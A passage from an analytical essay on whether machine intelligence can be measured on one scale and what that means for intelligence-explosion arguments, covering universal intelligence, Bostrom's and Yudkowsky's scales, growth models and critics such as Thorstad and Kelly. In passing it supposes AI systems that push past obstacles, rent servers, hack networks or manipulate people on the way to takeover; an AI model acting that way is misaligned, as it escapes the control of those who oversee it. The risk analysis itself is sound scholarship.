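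In their formal version, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess. Goals enter the formula only through rewards, so giving an agent a new goal means putting it in a new environment.

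The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set *E*.

- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
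- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight.

Infinitely many environments cannot all count equally, so they must be weighted. Legg and Hutter based their weighting on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already reward people for using it. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58. If simple environments carry more weight, agents that expect simple patterns will score better on average.

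The formula ranks some systems as one would hope. Deep Blue would earn a high reward in chess, but the formula gives chess little weight because it is so complicated, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that keeps a table of its actions and the rewards that followed would outrank Deep Blue, because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. AIXI ranks highest. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, weights them by simplicity and always chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter were unsure where humans belong. They thought the human brain is so specialised for its own senses that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms.

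Legg and Hutter listed among their measure's advantages that it lets us compare agents "on a single scale". They knew that nobody can compute the score exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in every case, and they offered the measure as a definition, not a test. They also hoped to avoid a bias in IQ tests, whose results depend on which problems the testers include and how they weight them.

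The weights still matter. In a simplified case with two environments, agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent B earns 0.4 and 0.8, so the weights determine which agent scores higher overall.

| Weights of the two environments | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.68 |

A is more intelligent under one set of weights and B under the other, although neither agent has changed. In the real formula, the weights come from program lengths, which depend on the reference machine. A program that is short in one programming language can be long in another.

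Legg and Hutter noted that changing the machine changes program lengths by no more than a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. They expected this amount to be small for reasonable machines. But the formula puts program length in an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a suitable choice of reference machine can bring AIXI's score close to zero while other agents score close to 1. Suppose an environment gives no further reward to any agent that starts with the same action as AIXI, and full reward forever to any agent that starts differently. If the chosen reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with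 another action scores at least 0.999. Conversely, any agent that a computer could run, including one that does nothing, can score as close as we like to the maximum on some reference machine.

Leike and Hutter also proved that across all computable environments no agent dominates any other. If two agents ever act differently, some environment rewards the first agent's choice forever and punishes the second's, and another does the reverse. Dominance can rank systems on a limited list of tasks, but ranking them across all computable environments requires weighting the environments. The all-tasks average in *From AGI to ASI* also needs weights to rank systems.

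A defender of universal intelligence can reply that these reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. But it is hard to say which machine is natural. They describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to decide this by comparing how long a program each machine needs to simulate the others. He looked for a stable set of weights over the machines and found that none exists. One could instead require a machine to have short translation programs to and from some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard.

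*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor altogether. There is good reason to distrust that appeal in arguments about risk, because simplicity may help us guess which explanation is true, but it doesn't make an environment important. Someone who worries about what a machine could do to us should give most weight to laboratories, markets and governments, none of which is simple.

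### From village idiot to Einstein

The best-known scale for machine intelligence is a drawn line with no formula. Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) describes two lines that he often drew in lectures. The first runs from "Village Idiot" to "Einstein" and shows intelligence as we meet it in everyday life, which he called "a rather parochial view". On the second, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, and the line continues far to the right.

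Yudkowsky's drawing was meant to show his audience that the best human need not be anywhere near the limit of possible intelligence. Because we deal socially only with other humans, we get the impression that the village idiot and Einstein mark the two ends of the scale. If they did, a machine at the village idiot's level would still have most of the scale to climb, and no machine could surpass Einstein.

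Bostrom adapted the drawing in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that the gap between a dull person and a clever one looks large only from a human point of view, and that their minds are otherwise almost indistinguishable. He also suggested that machines might cross this gap quickly because it is so short. Among the popular accounts that followed, *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* describes the human range as a very narrow band on the spectrum of possible intelligence, and suggests that AI might leap over it before we know what has happened. Its author grants that treating intelligence as one-dimensional is a simplification made for the sake of the analogy.

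The line has no unit, so nothing fixes the distances along it. Suppose we use brain weight. A mouse's brain weighs less than half a gram, a chimpanzee's about 400 grams and a human's about 1,350 grams. Humans bunch together as in the drawing, except that Einstein, whose brain weighed 1,230 grams, is to the left of the average person. If we use chess ratings instead, human players spread out over more than 2,000 points and the chimpanzee isn't on the line. Similarity of design doesn't settle the spacing either, because the main parts that Einstein's brain shares with the village idiot's, such as the prefrontal cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum, are also found in a mouse's.

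Yudkowsky's main point, that there is room above Einstein, survives this objection because it requires only that some possible mind would rank above Einstein in intelligence. The claim that the village idiot and Einstein are close together is about distances, so it requires at least an interval scale.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not require a single scale of intelligence, because one can check domain by domain whether an intellect far outperforms humans. He pointed out that systems with quite different strengths could meet the definition, and he distinguished three forms of superintelligence.

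- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, Bostrom estimated, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, much as humans are smarter than other animals.

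A collective works best on problems that divide into parts, while speed helps most when each step depends on the one before. Some problems might be solvable only by a mind of higher quality, as Vinge had suggested with his sped-up dog. Bostrom expected that each form could eventually build the other two, so in the long run all three could achieve the same things.

In the same book, Bostrom was sceptical of extending human test scores to machines. He wrote that if we somehow established that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, since it might be a bundle of special-purpose programs for answering test questions. He instead listed abilities that would make a machine powerful, including strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking and technological research.

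### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky returned to the definition of intelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In an online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they define intelligence by the work it does, as one might define an engine. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster in a wheel have little in common inside, but all turn some other form of energy into motion. Intelligence does two kinds of work, prediction (anticipating what one will observe) and steering (bringing about a chosen outcome). On this view, the things we call intelligent need not share a mechanism. The stock market predicts company share prices, the chess program Stockfish steers chess games towards checkmate, and neither works much like a brain.

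Yudkowsky and Soares argue that there is roughly one good way to score predictions, which is to use the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Suppose a forecaster thinks that the sky has an 80 per cent chance of being blue. If we award points in proportion to the probability itself, an honest forecast of 80 and 20 per cent earns 0.68 points on average, but claiming to be certain of blue earns 0.8, so the rule encourages overconfidence. With the logarithm, the honest forecast does best on average, and a forecaster who was certain and wrong gets an infinitely bad score. The total score is also the same whether we ask about the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or as two.

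This makes the score objective once we have chosen the questions, but it gives us no way to choose them. The stock market forecasts share prices better than almost any individual, and a language model is better at guessing the next word on a web page. Which of them is the better predictor overall depends on how many questions of each kind we ask, which is the same weighting problem that universal intelligence has.

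Steering is harder to score, because we also have to know where the system is trying to go. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that Alice likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, while Bob has the opposite tastes. If each ends up with a pineapple pizza, Bob has steered well and Alice has made a mistake, even though the outcome is the same. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some of the skill doesn't depend on the goal, since we can teach people to drive without knowing where they will want to go.

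Prediction also depends on steering. To make good predictions about physics, one has to design experiments, obtain equipment and change plans when something goes wrong, all of which is steering. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that we cannot count on building a superintelligence that only predicts. They worry that better training makes a more capable machine's predictions more accurate, because there is only one reality to predict, but does not in the same way bring its goals closer to ours. This worry depends on machines becoming good at predicting and steering in the domains that matter for power, but not on having a number for how intelligent they are.

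## Does an intelligence explosion need a single quantity?

Good predicted an intelligence explosion in 1965 without saying how fast anything would grow. Later writers proposed growth models, most of which use a variable *I* for intelligence, although nobody has found an agreed way to measure it. The lack of a measure is a serious problem if the prediction depends on *I*, but it matters much less if the same argument works for something we can count, such as transistors or hours of research.

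### Three models of self-improvement

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned Good's paragraph into a step-by-step argument. He writes "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. Once people have built an AI+, it can design a successor more intelligent than itself by at least some fixed amount. The successor can do the same, and after enough generations the result is AI++.

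Chalmers thought the most crucial assumption was the proportionality thesis. According to this thesis, a designer that is more intelligent than another by some proportion can design machines that are more intelligent by at least the same proportion. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, after 49 generations the machines are over a hundred times as intelligent as the first. But if the gain halves each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

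Machines could also get faster. Suppose that a machine takes two years to design a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent and runs twice as fast. The successor needs only one year for its own design, the next machine needs six months, and infinitely many generations fit into four years. Physical limits would stop this long before then, as Chalmers acknowledged. But we can measure the shrinking design time with a clock, without needing a measure of intelligence.

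Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, to discuss the question of speed. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting uranium atoms. It fades if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. Fermi's team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod until *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge late, from the decay of fission products. If the neutrons that emerge at once had alone given a *k* of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

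Yudkowsky asked what the equivalent of *k* would be for AI that puts its abilities into improving AI, and he sketched three possible futures.

- *k* below 1, the "intelligence fizzle": each small gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power. Millions of artificial copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little more than one, and are not worth what they cost.
- *k* slightly above 1, the "intelligence combustion": AI gradually speeds up an economy that was already growing exponentially. No single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction of the progress, and people have some time to react.
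- *k* far above 1, the "intelligence explosion": an AI rewrites its own software or acquires far more hardware, without having to wait for anyone to build a new chip factory.

He did not mean this as an argument by analogy. He pointed out that uranium does not try to push the rod back out, whereas an AI might look for a way around an obstacle. Another difference is that nobody can count intelligence the way Fermi could count neutrons, where everyone who counts gets the same *k*.

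Bostrom's model, from *Superintelligence*, is an equation:

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

*O* is optimization power, Bostrom's term for the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. (Yudkowsky uses the same term for the ability to steer the future.) *R* is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. If the system works on itself, *O* rises with its intelligence, *I*, and if *R* is constant, *I* grows exponentially.

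Bostrom also considered a recalcitrance of 1/*I*, so that a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve. Suppose that outside engineers alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, and that the system starts out contributing as much as they do. Then

d*I*/d*t* = *aI*(1 + *I*)

where *I* starts at 1 and *a* is 0.0385 per month. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months, the figures that Thorstad (2024) gives for Bostrom's model in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Bostrom provided no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance, as Benthall (2015) notes in *Don't Fear the Reaper*.

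### The same history in different units

Suppose that three successive machines score 10, 20 and 30 on some test. Each improvement is as large as the one before, so *k* is 1. If we square the scores, they become 100, 400 and 900, the gains are 300 and 500, and *k* is about 1.7. If we take square roots instead, *k* is about 0.8. All three sets of numbers rank the machines in the same order, so if the scores record only which machine is better, we cannot tell a fizzle from an explosion.

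The growth equations have the same problem. If *I* starts at 1 and

d*I*/d*t* = *I*

then *I* = e^*t*, which is exponential growth. But log *I* = *t*, so anyone who plots the logarithm sees a straight line. Even growth to infinity can become a straight line. If

d*I*/d*t* = *I*²

and *I* again starts at 1, then *I* = 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1. Now define a new score, *J* = 1 − 1/*I*. Substituting for *I* gives *J* = *t*, so *J* rises steadily from 0 and never goes above 1.

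| Time *t* | *I* | *J* = 1 − 1/*I* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 |

Suppose a machine first designs a working fusion power plant when *I* reaches 10, which is when *J* reaches 0.9. The date is *t* = 0.9 on both scales. Changing the units changes the shape of the curve but not the dates of concrete feats, so the straight line is not reassuring. If every level of *I*, however high, brings some new feat, all of those feats happen before *t* = 1.

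Some disputes about the explosion can't be settled until someone specifies how to measure intelligence. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered that his definitions require each machine to beat its predecessor by at least a fixed amount. For the machines in the table with an *I* of 1, 2 and 4, the gains in *I* are 1 and 2, which satisfies Chalmers's definition, but the gains in *J* are 0.5 and 0.25, which is McDermott's shrinking series.

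Recalcitrance also changes with the scale. If optimization power equals *I*, then d*I*/d*t* = *I*² implies a recalcitrance of 1/*I*, so the machine gets easier to improve as it gets better. On the *J* scale, the same growing optimization power produces steady progress, so recalcitrance equals *I* and rises without limit. Bostrom's supporters and critics could agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether AI was getting harder to improve.

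The AI researcher Marcus Hutter, co-author of the universal intelligence measure, ran a similar calculation in the opposite direction in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He imagined a world that consists only of chess, where perfect play sets a ceiling of 1. A program might approach that ceiling steadily, with its intelligence *I* equal to *t* at time *t*. The rescaled score 1/(1 − *I*) then goes to infinity as *t* approaches 1. Hutter thought the original scale more plausible, because a program at *t* + 0.001 is only slightly better than one at *t*. But he also suggested that in a society of nearly perfect agents, a tiny lead might decide who survives, as split seconds decide races. The universal intelligence measure has a ceiling too, the score of the theoretical agent AIXI, so intelligence cannot grow to infinity on that scale. Hutter did not know how far below this ceiling humans are.

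Chalmers acknowledged that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. His first remedy was to consider only measures that agree well enough with our intuitions. This doesn't help much, because the definition of AI++ compares the sizes of two gaps, and we know intuitively that Einstein was cleverer than a mouse but not by how much. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci raised this problem at one of Chalmers's talks and later wrote, on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank, that distinguishing AI from AI+ or AI++ would require a quantitative measure.

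Chalmers's other remedy was to restate the argument without intelligence. In this version, *G* is any ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and *H* is any ability we care about, such as scientific reasoning. If people can build a machine with more *G* than they have, and a machine with more *G* can always build one with proportionately more, then *G* explodes. If *H* rises with *G*, then *H* explodes too. *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012), a blog post on the argument, concludes that the dispute over general intelligence is a "red herring".

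That is right about general intelligence, but Chalmers's version still contains a quantity. He requires that if one machine has 20 per cent more *G* than another, it can build machines with at least 20 per cent more *G* than the other can. Percentages make sense only on a ratio scale, so *G* has to be something like speed or the number of working researchers. Levels of *H* only need to be ranked, because the requirement is that any level of *H* must be reachable with a high enough level of *G*.

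We can also drop *G* and predict what machines will be able to do. For example, someone might predict that within two years of the first machine that matches the best AI researchers, machines will be able to design new weapons, break into most computer networks and run a company without human help. This prediction needs no unit of intelligence, and anyone could check whether it came true on time. It is also closer to people's worry that an explosion would leave little time to react.

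### Definitions that decide the answer

Some definitions of intelligence rule out an explosion regardless of the evidence. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, measures intelligence with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. After all the finite numbers comes ω, then ω + 1, and so on. Computer programs can represent many of these numbers. An agent's intelligence is the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal that the agent can recognise from a program that represents it.

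Suppose agent A designs agent B, knows B's code, and knows that B believes only truths. A can then find a program for the smallest ordinal larger than all those B recognises. A therefore recognises a larger ordinal than B does, and scores higher. On this measure, no system can design a more intelligent system that it fully understands and trusts.

Alexander admits that agents probably cannot all be ranked by intelligence, and compares the measure to IQ, which gives each person a single number anyway. Part of the result holds without the measure, namely that there can be no endless chain of agents in which each one knows the code and the truthfulness of the next. But the proof does not cover the case where two designers each write half of the code and keep their halves secret from each other. Neither knows the whole code, and their creation could be more intelligent than both.

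Machine learning is a bigger exception to the theorem, because engineers who train a neural network have its code but do not know that everything it believes is true. The measure also ignores performance. Alexander's agents sit in an empty room and list theorems forever, so a designer could rank above a machine that beats the designer at every practical task.

Yudkowsky objected to a definition by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney for a similar reason. Mahoney counted a program as improving itself only if its Kolmogorov complexity increased while it ran in isolation. The complexity of an isolated deterministic program provably grows no faster than the logarithm of time, which seems to make an explosion impossible. Yudkowsky replied that the proof matters only if a machine has to increase its complexity in this way before it can do anything impressive in the real world, which he called "blatantly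 false". He imagined a program that works on its own code for a week, becomes able to predict the structure of proteins, and uses that ability to build molecular machinery. He argued that a definition of self-improvement that excludes this program is the wrong one.

Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher, argued that ordinary computers can never reach AI++ because they cannot create machines that compute what no ordinary computer can. Chalmers answered that if human minds are computable, then mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all belong to the same class of machine, so intelligence can evidently vary widely within that class. The philosopher Daniel Dennett worried that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be too centred on humans. Chalmers thought this would do little harm, since such a measure would at least capture something we care about.

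### Do the returns diminish?

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come near the human level, but objects to the growth rates an explosion requires. Growth would have to stay fast over several orders of magnitude, and fast growth often stops. For example, the world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

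Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis with a single example. He wrote that the difference between Turing and an average person in the ability to design things seems small, but Turing's designs led to the computer and the average person's led to nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this example covers only one moment at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but far worse at designing machines, so the example does not show that intelligence made the difference. It is also unclear why we should call the difference between Turing and an average designer small, and without a scale for design ability, the example cannot show that a small cause had a large effect.

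Chalmers reported a parody of Good's argument that a teacher in one of his audiences had made. A "superteacher" is better than any existing teacher at every part of the job. Training teachers is part of the job, so a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects this. A teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain probably sets a limit. Designers of machines can change the system that learns as well as its training, which is one reason to take Good's version more seriously. But the parody shows that the proportionality thesis needs separate evidence for each ability.

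Thorstad is most persuaded by evidence that research has become less productive. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, a trend known as Moore's law, but only because companies increased their research effort about eighteenfold. Early researchers find the easy ideas and leave the hard ones, and Thorstad argues that machines doing research would face the same problem.

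If ideas get harder to find, whether an explosion stops depends on how fast the supply of research grows. Suppose that machines do the research on chips, so that each doubling of chip performance doubles the amount of research done per month. If each doubling takes three times as much research as the last, it takes one and a half times as long, and progress slows. If each takes twice as much research, the pace is constant. If each takes one and a half times as much research, it takes three-quarters as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings would take a total of four times as long as the first.

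The figures for Moore's law are on the explosive side of that line. There were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteenfold, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the last. If the supply of research had doubled each time, progress would have sped up enormously. This calculation favours an explosion, since it assumes that doubling chip performance doubles useful research, and it leaves out the time needed to build factories. But it shows, using only counts of transistors and researchers, that falling productivity is not enough to rule out an explosion.

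Thorstad's argument from performance does depend on the units used to measure performance. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues and says that exponential growth in computing power has led at best to linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The gains in chess and Go are measured in Elo ratings, and a linear gain in Elo is an exponential gain in the odds of winning, as in Ord's example of chess programs. Thorstad invites defenders to produce other measures that rise exponentially. The odds of winning are one such measure. AI models' time horizons have since become another, where a time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time.

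Another of Thorstad's objections makes better use of units. Chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, so if intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Thorstad argues that anyone who believes this should explain what kind of intelligence they mean and why a thousand times more of it would bring godlike powers. That is a fair demand of anyone who predicts that intelligence will multiply, but someone who predicts only what AI systems will be able to do doesn't have to meet it.

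Physical limits are harder to dismiss, because they do not depend on how we score anything. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them. Growth of this kind must end somewhere. Chalmers answers that it only has to continue long enough to take machines far past us, and that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the upper limit of intelligence.

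Benthall looks for limits in one particular ability. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, as optimization power does, then intelligence eventually grows at a constant rate and nothing explodes. To find out whether recalcitrance does rise, Benthall proposes to look at specific tasks, and chooses prediction because so many other abilities depend on it. A system that predicts by updating its beliefs on evidence can improve in four ways:

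- It can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are perfect.
- It can calculate faster, until it reaches the limit of its hardware.
- It can start from better assumptions, but it has no way to choose these intelligently without evidence.
- It can get better data, but it has to go out into the world for them.

Benthall concludes that a machine cannot get far by rewriting its own code, and that people who worry about AI should pay attention to who controls data and computers.

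This is an argument against a program becoming superintelligent overnight in a sealed box. It is weaker against an AI that earns money, rents servers and runs experiments, and Benthall accepts that the difficulty of getting hardware and data depends on the AI's surroundings. Knowing that accuracy has a limit also does not tell us how close today's systems are to it. The method is sound, though, and it does not need *I*, because we can ask how hard it is to improve at prediction without knowing how prediction contributes to intelligence as a whole.

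### When abilities improve unevenly

The growth models treat the improving system as if all its abilities rose together, but current AI does not behave like that. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind describe leading models as jagged because they perform like experts on many hard tasks and fail at others that most people find simple. If AI research takes many different abilities, the weak ones could slow the research as a whole.

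If a research project takes 100 days, and AI speeds up 80 of them by a factor of 100 but leaves the other 20 unchanged, the 80 days shrink to 0.8 and the project takes 20.8 days. The overall speed-up is 100/20.8, or about 4.8. Even if the 80 days shrank to nothing, the speed-up would be only 5. Thorstad makes the same point about algorithms. If we can speed up nine-tenths of the steps and not the rest, the whole algorithm can run at most ten times as fast.

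| Share of research time that AI speeds up 100 times | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2.0 |
| 80 per cent | 4.8 |
| 95 per cent | 16.8 |
| 99 per cent | 50.3 |
| 100 per cent | 100 |

Defenders of the intelligence explosion argument can reply that the slow steps will get automated too. When 80 per cent of the work takes almost no time, improvements to the remaining 20 per cent speed up research the most, so there is every reason to put both people and machines to work on it. In the table, going from automating 50 per cent of the work to 80 per cent makes research a little over twice as fast, but going from 80 to 99 per cent makes it ten times as fast. A bottleneck might therefore hold progress back for years and then disappear quickly. Researchers can also avoid some slow steps, for example by using quick simulations to choose which slow experiments to run.

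This reply works only for steps that somebody can speed up. A training run that needs a month on all of a company's chips still takes a month, however clever the engineers are, and new chips need factories, mines and power stations. Thorstad doubts that anyone could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. Yudkowsky's fastest scenario addresses this by assuming that an AI could make a lot of progress with software and existing hardware before it needed to build anything.

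A second reply is that a set of abilities can explode almost as well as a single one. Chalmers noted that *G* and *H* could amplify each other, so neither would have to amplify itself. In a simple model, research depends on two abilities, coding (*G*) and designing experiments (*H*), which both start at 1. Coding improves at the rate √(*GH*), so research slows if either ability lags behind.

- If *H* improves at the same rate, both abilities grow exponentially. At *t* = 10 each has grown about 22,000 times.
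- If *H* never improves, then *G* = (1 + *t*/2)². At *t* = 10 it has grown only 36 times, and there is no explosion.
- If *H* improves at a tenth of the rate of *G*, growth is still exponential in the long run, at about a third of the original rate.

So an explosion can still happen when progress is very uneven, provided that every ability research depends on keeps improving along with the others. A single ability that never improves can stop it. If the two abilities are such poor substitutes for each other that research can go no faster than the weaker one allows, *G* improves only at a constant rate while *H* is stuck. The bundle therefore does not require a single quantity, but it does require every essential ability to keep improving, which a single quantity would have guaranteed.

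### Automating research task by task

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed thinking of advanced AI as a large collection of services instead of a self-improving machine. Each service does a bounded job, such as translating texts, designing circuits or testing software. Some do AI research and help people develop better services, so AI technology as a whole improves itself, although no single system has to rewrite its own code. Drexler called the result comprehensive AI services and argued that it could give people superhuman help with almost any task.

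In Drexler's picture, the collection gains new abilities at an increasing rate, and *I* does not describe anything in it. This makes the explosion less dependent on a single quantity, but it weakens the link from an explosion to a takeover, because the abilities are spread over many systems and none of them needs goals beyond its own job. A critic can answer that one agent with all of these abilities would be more convenient than a collection that people have to coordinate, and that the services would make such an agent easier to build. The research agents of 2026 fit Drexler's picture only partly, because people often give them bounded jobs, but the same general model can do many different ones.

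In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, built a growth model that divides the thinking people do for a living, including AI research, into tasks and estimates what share of them AI could perform. As AI takes over more tasks, research on chips and software speeds up, which brings the remaining tasks within reach sooner. The model includes both of Thorstad's main worries, that ideas get harder to find and that the tasks people still do hold back the rest. Davidson measured the speed of the transition by the time AI takes to go from being able to do 20 per cent of these tasks, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do all of them. He gave about even odds that this would take less than three years.

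That definition does not include a measure of intelligence, and the share of tasks has a natural zero and a natural maximum. But an earlier stage of the model does rely on a single quantity. Davidson assumed that the tasks AI can do depend on effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Each task has a threshold, and AI passes the thresholds in order as effective compute rises. A jagged system might not follow that order, and could do some tasks with very high thresholds while failing at others with much lower ones.

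OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports OpenAI's view that humans "are still central to AI development".

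The success rate doubled in seven months, while the failure rate fell by less than a third, from 77 to 54 per cent. Neither figure measures how much faster research has become. If tasks like these took up all of a researcher's time, and the agents finished 46 per cent of the work instantly while the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.9 times as fast. The true effect could be smaller, because people have to check the agents' work and clean up after failures. It could also be larger, because agents can run many experiments that nobody would otherwise have time for.

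The gap between 79 and 25 per cent matters more for an explosion than the average does. If a project needs one task of each kind, and success at one does not affect the chance of success at the other, the agents would finish the project without help about 20 per cent of the time. A perfect success rate on monitoring would raise that to only 25 per cent, whereas doubling the success rate on serving code would raise it to about 40 per cent.

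## Does it make sense to call a machine smarter than humans?

OpenAI's research agents do some of an engineer's tasks well and others badly, so it is hard to say whether they are more or less intelligent than the engineer. Several critics think the question makes no sense, for these agents or for any future machine. If the critics are right, the standard argument about AI risk fails at its first step, where machines reach a human level of intelligence and then pass it.

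### Many dimensions

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog, The Technium, that intelligence "is not a single dimension", so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He blamed the misconception on drawings like Bostrom's, which run from a small animal to a genius as if intelligence were loudness in decibels. Kelly preferred to compare a mind to a symphony, whose instruments differ in pitch, tempo and melody as well as volume. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but its other abilities are much weaker than ours.

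Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). He did not dispute that intelligence may have many dimensions, but he denied that Kelly's conclusion follows. Playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing, accurate hitting, powerful hitting and judging which pitches not to swing at. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of these skills (a case of dominance), and is therefore a better centre fielder. Felten expected machines to pass us gradually, in more and more dimensions, rather than on a particular day.

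A reader of Felten's post pointed out that we know the component skills of a centre fielder much better than those of intelligence. This limits what dominance can show, because a machine that beats us at every skill on a list may still lose to us at one that nobody thought to include.

Kelly also predicted that machines as a class would exceed us in many dimensions but that no single machine would do everything better than we do. Two hundred years after the industrial revolution, machines can outrun us, outlift us and cut more precisely, yet no one machine beats an average person at every physical task. The prediction may turn out to be right, but it undermines his claim about meaning, because he couldn't make it without being able to describe a machine that does everything better than we do. The comparison with physical machines isn't very comforting either, since tractors and lorries replaced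 working horses without being able to do everything a horse can.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell answered Kelly with the example of chimpanzees, which probably have better short-term memory than humans. By Kelly's standard, it would then be meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees, but Russell thought this would do little to help the chimpanzees.

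*Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, discusses how to compare intelligence when each side is better at different things. If one sister composes better music and the other writes better novels, it may be hard to say which is smarter. But if one sister is better at one thing and the other is better at two thousand, Yudkowsky and Soares think it is "a little silly" to insist that they are equally smart. If all the leads were the same size, the sisters would be equal only if the one skill counted for as much as the two thousand combined.

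Nobody can count skills without first deciding where one ends and the next begins. Novel-writing could be one skill, or it could be plotting, dialogue, pacing and a hundred others, and anyone who divides it finely enough can give the novelist the higher count. Yudkowsky and Soares have a better argument, because it depends on which skills matter and not on how many there are. They say that to predict what AI will do to us, we need only see that it is getting better at an ever wider range of skills and will eventually surpass us at skills of immense practical importance.

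Kelly's objection therefore refutes the idea that intelligence lies along a single line, and anyone who measures it with a single number has to justify doing so. One system can still be ranked above another if it is better at everything that matters for the purpose. When each is better at some of those things, whether they can be ranked remains an open question.

### The ladder of animals

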